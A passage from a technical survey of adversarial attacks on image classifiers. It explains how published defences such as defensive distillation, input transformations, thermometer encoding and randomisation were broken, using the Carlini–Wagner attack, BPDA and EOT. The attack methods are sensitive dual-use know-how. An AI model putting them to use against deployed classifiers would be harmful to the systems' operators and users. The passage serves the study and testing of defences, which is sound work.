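On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded only 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average, compared with 36.4 on the distilled one. The test therefore gave no sign that distillation added robustness. It did not show that distilled networks are easier to attack, because, as Carlini and Wagner pointed out, they had designed their changes to the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison was not entirely fair. The test also covered only one dataset and one kind of perturbation, so a defender could still have hoped that the problem was specific to JSMA.

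### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The following month Carlini and Wagner released *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which contains a more general attack. It looks for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that makes the network assign a chosen wrong label $t$. In its $L_2$ version it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where the second term measures how far the attack is from its goal:

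$$f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa \Big)$$

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit. While another class leads, $f$ is positive, and the attack can lower it by changing the image further. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ stops falling once the target class ties for the highest logit, and from then on the attack can improve only by making the perturbation smaller.

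Computing $f$ from the logits avoids the softmax, so large logits no longer push the gradient towards zero. If training multiplies all the logits by 100, the gradient of $f$ becomes 100 times as long and points in the same direction.

The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the attack barely changes the original image, and if it is too large, the attack puts little weight on keeping the perturbation small. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest value that works. This search also compensates for the temperature, since logits that are 100 times as large need a $c$ that is 100 times as small.

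The usual loss, cross-entropy for the target class, worked poorly for the attack even on undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner found that its average gradient was $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A loss weight $c$ large enough to move the attack away from the original image was therefore about half a million times too large near the adversarial example. In their comparison of seven objective functions on MNIST, cross-entropy produced perturbations roughly 25% larger than the logit difference did.

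The result must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Clipping values that stray outside the range creates another flat spot: once a value has gone well above 1, small changes to it have no effect and its gradient is zero. The attack instead optimises a new variable $w$, from which it computes the image:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, every choice of $w$ gives a valid image. The attack starts from several random points near the original, in case one leads to a poor solution. It then rounds each value to one of the 256 brightness levels an image file can store.

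For the $L_0$ distance, the attack runs its $L_2$ version, finds the pixel that contributed least, locks it at its original value, and repeats until changing the remaining pixels is no longer enough to succeed. For $L_\infty$, the attack penalises every change above a threshold, because penalising only the largest change makes the search alternate between two pixels. It lowers the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes fall below it.

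All three versions succeeded on every image tried, with and without distillation. The table gives the average perturbation size for randomly chosen target labels, with distillation at a temperature of 100.

| Distance | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
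| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This fits the MNIST results but slightly understates the effect on CIFAR-10, where the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances both rose by about 80%. Even so, the $L_\infty$ perturbation on CIFAR-10 was still only 0.023, or about six brightness levels out of 255, which is within the usual budget of eight. The attack only gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, so the real increase could be smaller.

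They also retrained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA failed more often as the temperature rose, as in the original tests. For the new $L_2$ attack, the average distance to an adversarial example was almost uncorrelated with temperature (a correlation of −0.05).

### What the change of scale leaves unexplained

Dividing a distilled network's logits by $T$ restores the optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which had failed because its gradients rounded to zero. However, Carlini and Wagner report that distillation still resists the fast gradient sign method after the division, and they say that they cannot explain why. This resistance shows that a distilled network is not an exact copy of an ordinary one with larger logits, since the division would then make every old attack work again.

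JSMA's failure on distilled networks is similarly puzzling, because its original version works directly on the logits, where no softmax can flatten the gradient. Carlini and Wagner point out that this version treats all logits as equally important. If changing a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, the attack rejects that pixel, even though the network is very unlikely to predict the latter class. They argue that distillation magnifies this flaw. But multiplying all the logits by the same number would not change which pixels the attack selects, so the distilled network's logits must differ from an ordinary network's in more than scale.

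The larger distances on CIFAR-10 suggest the same thing. Distillation probably changes the function a network learns, and may move its decision boundaries a little further from the images. Either way, the defence failed, because the stronger attacks found adversarial examples at small distances every time.

### Attacks that do not need the network's gradients

Attacks that don't rely on a distilled network's gradients do well against it, as we would expect if hidden gradients were the main obstacle. One example is the substitute-model attack, which Papernot and colleagues, in their work on that attack, tested on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they ran it directly on the distilled networks, but it succeeded at every temperature when they ran it on an undistilled substitute and transferred the images. So whatever stops the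 method when it is run directly on a distilled network, it can produce images that fool that network when run on a substitute.

Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples transfer without any queries by using the parameter $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 40$, the attack continues until the target class's logit is at least 40 higher than any other. The model used to make the image then misclassifies it with high confidence, and such images transfer better. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, the transfer rate rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. From an ordinary network to a distilled one, it reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$.

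The higher figure could mean that distillation makes transfer somewhat harder. But distillation did not prevent transfer, and Carlini and Wagner regard preventing it as a minimum requirement for any defence. However, larger values of $\kappa$ require larger perturbations, so this experiment provides less evidence about very small perturbations than the direct attack does.

Attacks that use only the target's outputs also succeed against defensive distillation. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which sees only the predicted label. By the paper's measure of perturbation size, the attack needed 0.0036 on an ordinary MNIST network and 0.0042 on a distilled one. On CIFAR-10 the size more than doubled, from 0.0000056 to 0.000013, but remained tiny. The fast gradient sign method failed on both distilled networks. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled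 Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes another successful attack that uses only the probabilities a distilled network outputs.

### How the inventors replied

A few days after the first break, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) defended the method in a short technical report dated 19 July, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. They tested distillation against the fast gradient sign method on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time on an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time on one distilled at a temperature of 100.

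The 2015 tests had used only JSMA, so this result answers one reasonable doubt by showing that the defence also stopped a second, quite different attack. But that was another existing attack and was not adapted to the defence, and the report does not test what happens after dividing the logits by $T$.

The fast gradient sign method is also a poor witness here. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient ought to be as good as a large one. If the entry rounds to zero, however, its sign is zero too, and the attack leaves that pixel alone. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes this failure for attacks based on cross-entropy in general. An attack whose gradients are all zero returns the original image. Its success rate is then just the network's ordinary error rate, and on these MNIST networks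 that was between about 0.5% and 2%. A success rate below 1.5% may therefore mean that the attack did nothing to most of the images. (Zero gradients cannot be the whole story, given that dividing the logits did not rescue the attack.)

Papernot and McDaniel (2017) concede much more in the second reply, *Extending Defensive Distillation*. They accept that attackers can evade the original defence, both by transferring adversarial examples from an undefended surrogate and by using optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. They attribute the second weakness to gradient masking and propose a different method under the same name.

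The new method keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the reason for the logits to grow. The first network no longer supplies probabilities as labels. It supplies a measure of its own uncertainty: the defender runs it 20 times on each training image, randomly switching off some neurons each time, and computes how much the logits vary. The second network has an additional output, an outlier class, and learns from labels that divide the probability between the correct class and this outlier class:

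$$k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \alpha u(x), \qquad k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha u(x)$$

Here $u(x)$ is the image's uncertainty divided by the highest uncertainty in the training set, and $\alpha$ is 0.9. An image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. The most uncertain image gets 0.1 and 0.9. An extra loss term is meant to handle very small perturbations.

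Papernot and McDaniel count an adversarial example as handled if the network assigns it either its original label or the outlier class. On MNIST, an undefended network misclassified 90.8% of adversarial examples from a version of the fast gradient method, 92.2% from JSMA and 96.0% from a Carlini–Wagner-style optimisation attack. The new network handled a large fraction of the fast gradient and JSMA examples as long as the perturbation's $L_2$ size stayed below 4. Its accuracy on clean images was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for the undefended network, and it assigned fewer than 1% of clean images to the outlier class.

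They also checked for masking by transferring adversarial examples from surrogate models, some with the defence and some without. The transferred attacks succeeded about as often as the direct ones. A strongly masked model would have been more vulnerable to transferred attacks than to direct ones, as the original distilled networks were, so this is evidence that the new version had fixed the masking.

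It is much weaker evidence of robustness. The optimisation attack still had what Papernot and McDaniel call an evasion window, at values of $\kappa$ between 2 and 2.5, and an attacker can choose $\kappa$. The favourable figure of 4 comes from the two older attacks. For comparison, Carlini and Wagner's attack had needed an average $L_2$ distance of only 2.2 on the original distilled networks. All the tests used MNIST, and Papernot and McDaniel call the evaluation preliminary. Neither reply supports the 2015 claim, because the first did not test the attack that had broken the defence and the second replaced most of the defence.

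### The same weakness in later work

Distillation is one of many changes that can stop an attack based on cross-entropy by making a network's logits large. Attack designers responded with attacks that do not depend on the scale of the logits. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that its attack returns the same image when a defender multiplies all the logits by a positive constant, because the attack uses differences between logits. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of logit differences, in which any common factor cancels out.

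Newer defences have had the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives some training images more weight in the loss than others. The reweighting had caused a subtle form of gradient masking, which became visible only when the attacker rescaled the logits, much as attackers had done to break distilled networks five years earlier.

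*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) again links robustness, in this case against PGD, to training at a high temperature. It attributes the robustness partly to gradients that give an attacker no clear direction and partly to the gradients being small. The lack of a clear direction might reflect a real change in what the network learns. But small gradients are what misled people about distillation, and PGD in its usual form ignores the size of a gradient unless it rounds to zero. An attack that does not depend on the scale of the logits would help to distinguish the two explanations.

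Reviews differ in how much of this history they report. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Carlini's work for the view that distillation needs to be combined with other defences. This is milder than Carlini and Wagner's finding that distillation provides little security at all. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still presents the fall in attack success from 95% to less than 0.5% as a remarkable improvement, and attributes it to gradients $10^{30}$ times smaller.

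## Do input transformations protect a classifier?

An input transformation is a function $g$ that the defender applies to every image before passing it to the classifier $f$, so the system computes $f(g(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. The defender hopes that $g$ will preserve whatever makes a cat recognisable but destroy the perturbation, which consists of thousands of small, precisely chosen changes. The defender can add $g$ to an existing classifier without retraining it, although retraining on transformed images helps.

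In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five transformations on ImageNet. They argued that a strong transformation should be random and have no usable derivative, so they planned from the start to obstruct the attacker's gradients. They expected a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, to be a weak defence because an attacker can compute gradients through it.

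### Four ways to clean an image

Bit-depth reduction rounds the colour values. Guo and colleagues kept three bits per value, which leaves eight brightness levels instead of 256. JPEG compression represents each small block of the image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, and this rounding erases much of the faint detail.

Total variance minimisation discards about half of the pixel values at random and rebuilds the simplest image that fits the rest. It looks for the image $z$ that minimises

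$$\|m \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for every value the defender kept and 0 for the others, so the first term holds $z$ close to the kept values. The total variation $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns of pixels, so the second term favours smooth images. Guo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.03.

Image quilting reuses none of the attacker's pixels. The defender collects a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from clean ImageNet photographs, replaces each patch of the incoming image with one picked at random from the ten most similar, and hides the seams. The attacker can still influence which patches the defender picks. (The fifth transformation averages the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops of the image.)

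Guo and colleagues measured the size of an attack as the $L_2$ length of the perturbation divided by that of the image. They made adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-50, an ImageNet network that classified about 76% of clean images correctly. When they transformed the adversarial images at test time only, random cropping gave 40–60% accuracy, and total variance minimisation and quilting gave 30–40%. Retraining the network on transformed images improved all the defences. Quilting then stopped 80–90% of the attacks, even when their size approached 0.08.

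In all these tests, the attacker behaved as if there were no transformation. Guo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around their defences and left that to future work.

### What rounding does to a perturbation

The linear classifier from the first section shows why small changes are hard to destroy. It has 3,072 inputs with weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker who moves every value by 8/255 (about 0.031) lowers its score by about 0.96. Suppose the defender rounds every value to one of eight levels, spaced 1/7 apart. Most of the attacker's changes disappear, because a change survives only if it carries a value across a rounding threshold. If the values are spread evenly, that happens to about 22% of them, or 675 values.

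Each of those 675 values jumps a full 1/7, however, which is 4.6 times as far as the attacker moved it. The total change in the score is

$$675 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{7} \approx 0.96$$

This is the same as without the rounding, because the rounding erases four fifths of the changes and magnifies the rest enough to make up for the loss.

The calculation depends on the values being spread evenly. On MNIST, nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1, so rounding to a single bit, with a threshold of 0.5, would undo most changes of 0.3. This does not carry over to photographs, whose pixel values are not concentrated at the two extremes.

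### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

So adversarial examples can survive rounding, but PGD does not find them, because the gradient through the rounding is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker wants is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_u f(u) \Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

The attacker can compute the gradient of the classifier at the transformed image, $\nabla_u f(u)$, but $J_g$, the table of derivatives of the transformation, is zero or undefined. However, a transformation that preserves the picture must satisfy $g(x) \approx x$. Athalye and colleagues therefore treat $g$ as the identity function when they compute derivatives, which replaces $J_g$ with the identity matrix. This is the simplest form of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.

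1. Apply the real transformation to the current image $x$ to get $g(x)$.
2. Run the classifier on $g(x)$ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $g(x)$.
3. Use that gradient to take a step from the untransformed image $x$, and project the result back into the budget.
4. Repeat.

$g(x) \approx x$ does not imply that the derivative of $g$ is close to 1. Rounding, for example, changes a value very little, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The identity is still the right substitute for rounding when computing gradients, because an attacker takes steps of finite size and so needs the average slope. Over a whole rounding interval, the rounded value rises exactly as much as the input, so the average slope is 1.

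The general method works on any layer without a usable derivative, including layers whose output looks nothing like their input. The attacker chooses a smooth function that approximates the layer, then uses the real layer in the forward pass and the smooth function's derivative in the backward pass. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out.

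The attacker runs the real transformation forwards and uses the stand-in only backwards. This measures the gradient at the image the classifier actually receives, so the attacker can keep adjusting the image until the defended system gives the wrong answer. If the identity were the stand-in in both directions, the transformation would drop out of the calculation and the attacker would be attacking the undefended classifier, which Guo and colleagues had already tried with limited success. Athalye and colleagues report that using the stand-in in both directions was many times less effective against one defence and did not work at all against another, which used a generative model to clean the image.

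"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" broke bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression by replacing each transformation with the identity function when computing gradients. Cropping is random, so the attack on it averaged gradients over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Breaking total variance minimisation and quilting required both techniques.

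Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the original results on another ImageNet network, where the strongest defences kept over 60% accuracy at an attack size of 0.01. This was the smallest size Guo and colleagues had considered. For an image whose values have a root mean square of 0.5, it amounts to a change of about 0.005 per value, or slightly more than one brightness level out of 255. At that size, Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% and produced the wrong label they had chosen every time. They broke the transformations one at a time, and for combinations they relied on earlier evidence that a group of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.

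### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, had a different reason for transforming the input. Goodfellow, who is one of the authors, had blamed adversarial examples on the near-linearity of neural networks, and the encoding is meant to break it. The defender replaces each pixel value with a row of bits that fills up like a thermometer. With $l$ levels, the bit in position $k$ is

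$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The 10-level code for a pixel value of 0.66 is 1111110000, because 0.66 exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. A value of 0.69 has the same code, and 0.71 has seven ones. When the input is a plain number, the first layer can only respond in proportion to it, but with ten bits the network can learn a separate weight for each level. Its response can then rise, fall and rise again as the pixel value increases.

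The encoding also makes ordinary gradient attacks impossible, because the bits do not change smoothly. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists this among the reasons the defence works. Buckman and colleagues also built an attack for their own defence, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), which searches over the discrete codes, and used it for adversarial training. They reported that their method raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%.

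For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard thresholds with ramps:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big)$$

For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding every positive entry up to 1 recovers the real code. The published formula rounds down, which would give ten zeros. The ramps have slope 1 in the first six positions and 0 in the others, so the attacker gets a usable gradient for the pixel by adding up the classifier's gradients for those six bits.

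The ramps approximate the code poorly. A network trained on ones and zeros has never received inputs like 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, which probably explains why this was the defence where using the ramps in both the forward and backward passes worked so much less well.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, as measured in the two attacks.

| Network | Under LS-PGA | Under BPDA |
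|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training on LS-PGA | 80% | 30% |

On its own, the encoding gave no measurable protection. BPDA cut accuracy to 1% at half the budget. With adversarial training, the encoded network reached 30%, well below the 47% to 50% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without the encoding. They attribute the gap to training against LS-PGA, which was too weak an attack. The lower accuracy therefore does not prove that the encoding does harm. Testing that would require training an encoded network on BPDA examples.

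In Buckman and colleagues' own tests, adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network and transferred to the encoded one reduced its accuracy to 67%. LS-PGA, which had full access to the encoded network, reduced it only to 80%. A direct attack that does worse than a transferred one is a sign of gradient masking, and the true white-box accuracy could not have been higher than 67%.

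### Squeezing and denoising

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) uses transformations to detect adversarial examples. The system classifies each image twice, once unchanged and once after "squeezing" it by reducing its colour depth or smoothing it. If the two sets of class probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the system rejects the image. With several squeezers combined, it detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and wrongly rejected about 5% of legitimate images.

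These figures come from eleven attacks made without knowledge of the detector. Xu and colleagues expect squeezing to make an informed attacker's task considerably harder, but they do not claim that the attacker must fail. To evade the detector, an attacker needs an image that gets similar, wrong predictions before and after squeezing. BPDA supplies the missing gradient for the squeezed copy, so the attacker can work on both predictions at once. Evading the detector still differs from breaking bit-depth reduction as a transformation, because the attacker has to satisfy two conditions within one budget.

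Success against an uninformed attack can also depend more on the attack than on the defence. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) measured how often various transformations restored the correct label on ImageNet. Rounding to five bits corrected 95.7% of images from the Carlini–Wagner attack but only 5.7% of those from the one-step gradient sign method. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, so it tends to leave the image only just across the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can push it back.

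The results for pixel deflection, which Prakash and colleagues proposed, show the same pattern. The defence replaces 100 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, with randomly chosen neighbours, mostly in the background, where a classifier depends less on individual pixels. It then removes noise by shrinking the image's wavelet coefficients, which measure detail at different scales. With a majority vote over ten runs, accuracy was 98.0% against the Carlini–Wagner attack and 81.5% against the one-step method, counting only images that the network had originally classified correctly.

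Prakash and colleagues knew that attackers could differentiate through a smooth transformation, and they chose pixel deflection partly because it is not differentiable. They did not test it against PGD, arguing that PGD does not scale well to large images.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a neural network to remove the perturbation. Their first version was trained to reproduce the clean pixels. On images attacked with a budget of 16 brightness levels, it cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining noise grew through the classifier's layers until it changed the answer.

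Their remedy was to train the denoiser on the classifier's internal responses instead of on pixels. If $f_l$ denotes the classifier's output at a late layer and $\hat{x}$ the denoised image, the training loss is

$$L = \| f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \|_1$$

This denoiser won a competition for defences at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper also claims robustness to white-box attacks, but acknowledges in a footnote that other researchers would call these attacks oblivious, meaning that the attacker does not know about the defence. The attacker had the classifier's weights but did not take into account the denoiser in front of it.

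Both defences appeared at CVPR 2018, a computer-vision conference. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced both to 0% accuracy on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255, stricter than the original papers had considered. Against pixel deflection, they combined PGD with BPDA and produced the chosen wrong label for 97% of images. They counted a success only if that label appeared in nine out of ten random runs.

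The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network with no randomness, so attacking it did not require BPDA. Athalye and Carlini ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, and every targeted attack succeeded. Liao and colleagues had reported good results because they had never attacked the whole system, not because of gradient masking.

### Does secrecy about the transformation help?

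A defender could reply that real attackers will not know which transformation is in use. Guo and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that their own defence might be stronger against an attacker without complete information about the quilting process. Liao and colleagues argued that protection against black-box attacks is more valuable because white-box attacks are less likely in practice.

Guo and colleagues' own measurements offer a partial test. They attacked a ResNet-50 retrained on quilted images in two ways, with perturbations of size 0.06. In one experiment they made the adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-50, and in the other on the retrained network itself. The attacker ignored the quilting step both times. The table gives the accuracy of the defended system. (DeepFool is an attack that repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it.)

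| Attack | Images made on an ordinary network | Images made on the retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.07% | 69.66% |
| One-step gradient sign | 65.45% | 39.55% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 65.59% | 33.22% |
| DeepFool | 65.20% | 34.54% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 64.11% | 30.51% |

Secrecy clearly helps when the attacker knows neither the weights nor the transformation and doesn't try to discover them. Hiding the transformation protects much less once the attacker has the weights. Accuracy then falls by roughly half, even though the attacker ignores the quilting. An attacker who also knows the transformation can reduce accuracy to 0%, though that result comes from a different network and a smaller perturbation.

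The reply is harder to judge in its narrower version, where the attacker knows that the defender uses quilting but doesn't know the details. Guo and colleagues took their patches from the public ImageNet training set, so an attacker could assemble a similar collection and run BPDA with it. An approximate copy of the process would probably be good enough, since BPDA already works with approximate gradients, but Athalye and colleagues did not try this.

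Secrecy also conflicts with one of the stated aims of Guo and colleagues, which was to build a defence that still works when the attacker has information about it. They criticised other defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

Athalye and Carlini reject oblivious attacks, in which the attacker is unaware of the defence, as a standard for evaluating defences. Carlini and Wagner had defined this setting only to show that some defences fail against even an extremely weak attacker, and many published defences already withstand such attacks. Athalye and Carlini argue that a serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Even in a black-box threat model, they argue, the attacker may know which defence the system uses and lack only its exact parameters.

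An attacker can sometimes defeat a defence without knowing its details by training a substitute network on the defended system's outputs. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) used this method against a thermometer-encoded CIFAR-10 classifier, with four substitute networks to craft adversarial examples without differentiating through the encoding.

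## Does randomisation protect a classifier?

Some of the transformations in the last section relied partly on randomness, but other defences rely on it almost entirely. They make the classifier behave a little differently each time it runs, so an attacker has to prepare an image without knowing which version will classify it.

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed random resizing and padding for ImageNet. For a network that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, the defender picks a random size $r$ from 299 to 330, resizes the image to $r$ by $r$, and places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 square of zeros. Each size allows $(332-r)^2$ positions, so there are 12,528 combinations of size and position. The method needs no retraining and very little computation. Combined with an adversarially trained network, it came second of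 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition with a score of 0.924. Adversarial training alone scored 0.773 and came 56th.

Stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues proposed in 2018, randomises the network instead of the image. Each time the network runs, the method sets the outputs of randomly chosen neurons in every layer to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. A neuron's chance of being zeroed depends on the size of its output. The method slightly reduces accuracy on clean images.

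### Expectation over Transformation

Both defences mislead an attacker who relies on the gradient from a single draw. The section on gradient masking describes a pixel whose gradient points the wrong way in 40% of draws. For that pixel, an average over ten draws points the right way 63% of the time, the wrong way 17% of the time, and is zero otherwise. An average over 100 draws points the right way about 97% of the time.

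EOT builds this averaging into an attack. Let $t$ be a random transformation that the defender picks with probability $p_t$. The attacker tries to raise the average loss over all the transformations. This average is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \sum_t p_t \, L(f(t(x)), y) = \sum_t p_t \, \nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)$$

The left side is the gradient of the expected loss, and the right side is the expected gradient. (The same holds for continuous random choices under mild conditions.) The attacker can estimate the right side by sampling:

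$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y)$$

Each step of the attack draws $k$ new transformations, averages their gradients, moves the image and projects it back into the perturbation budget. The sampling error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so quadrupling $k$ halves it. The attack does not need BPDA for resizing and padding, because every output pixel is either zero or a weighted sum of input pixels.

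The derivation assumes that the probabilities $p_t$ do not depend on the image. In activation pruning they do, since a neuron's chance of being zeroed depends on its output. The average gradient is only an approximation in this case, because it leaves out how the probabilities change with the image.

### How the two defences broke

Xie and colleagues had tested three attacks: one computed without the randomisation, one computed against a single fixed pattern, and one computed against a small fixed set of patterns. The strongest left an Inception v3 network with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. Xie and colleagues dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge.

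Athalye and colleagues found that the attack on a fixed set of patterns had overfitted to that set. EOT draws new patterns at every step, and it doesn't have to try all 12,528 because a random sample is enough to estimate the average over all of them. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, it cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% and produced the chosen wrong label for every image. An image counted as a success only if it worked in all ten trials. An image that works under 90% of the patterns would pass that test only 35% of the time, so these images must have worked under nearly all of them.

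Dhillon and colleagues had tested pruning only against an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. Athalye and colleagues first fixed a numerical fault in which dividing by numbers close to zero made the gradients explode. They then ran an attack with many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Under the stricter ten-out-of-ten rule, it was still below 10% at the larger budget.

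Other random defences did no better. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that adaptive attacks defeated three of them, including the random cropping of Guo and colleagues and a randomised form of feature squeezing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a defence with exponentially many random choices may not be exponentially harder to attack, because an image that fools the classifier under a moderate number of those choices often fools it under the others too. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that adding randomness without a principled reason rarely helps a defence.

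### Repeated tries

Suppose a randomised classifier mislabels a particular image 10% of the time. An attacker who submits it once will probably fail. The chance of failing 20 independent times is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, so the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is about 88%.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the advantage an attacker gains from repeated tries the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. They compare a random defence with a copy that fixes its random choices once and reuses them for every query. If the random version labels each of 100 images correctly 90% of the time, both versions get about 90 right on a single try. After 20 tries per image, the random version has labelled only about 12 of them correctly every time, while the fixed version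 still gets about 90 right. The chance that the random version labels an image correctly on all $N$ tries is $p^N$, where $p$ is its chance of doing so on one try.

One experiment on CIFAR-10 used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Other researchers use this method to prove bounds on robustness. The attacker only resubmitted the same image, without optimising anything. The random version was less robust than the fixed one at every number of copies tried, including the 100 used in the original defence.

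The argument applies where an attacker can easily make many queries and a failed attempt carries no penalty. The comparison between the two versions also assumes that the attacker sends the same image each time. An attacker who alters the image slightly between tries may get new chances against the fixed version too, so the fixed version's advantage could be smaller in practice.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) points to the opposite mistake, in which an evaluator counts an attack as successful because of an unlucky draw. If $T(x)$ is the randomly transformed image, it argues, the classifier to evaluate is the average

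$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(T(x))]$$

and the attacker should use enough draws to estimate that average accurately. Evaluations typically used only about 10 to 30.

Averaging solves the repeated-try problem. If single draws are wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote over 100 draws is practically never wrong. But if an attacker has raised the error rate of single draws to 60%, the same vote is wrong about 97% of the time. The averaged classifier $F$ is also deterministic, so a defender who averages over enough draws can no longer rely on unpredictability, and any remaining robustness must come from the transformation or the network.

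Lucas and colleagues tested whether robustness comes from randomness by running white-box attacks on fixed and random versions of three defences. Randomised smoothing was equally robust in both versions once it used about five noisy copies of each image. The two versions were also equally robust for a defence that adds noise to an image and then moves it towards images that a model rates as likely. DiffPure, which removes perturbations with a diffusion model, kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise, but alternating between three patterns also gave 88%. An attacker can easily average over three known patterns, so the 21-point gain may reflect a weak attack more than real protection.

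They cite *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao and colleagues, 2022) for the view that randomness in many defences does not help against white-box attacks. They add that it makes defences harder to evaluate. When a defence's behaviour is fixed, an evaluator can exhaustively search a small slice of the space around an image and check whether PGD misses anything there. They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer. Several search methods together found a set of images with adversarial examples in the slice. A single run of PGD found 63% of that set, and the exhaustive search found 95%. On an undefended network, the figures were 92% and 98%.

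### The game-theoretic case for randomness

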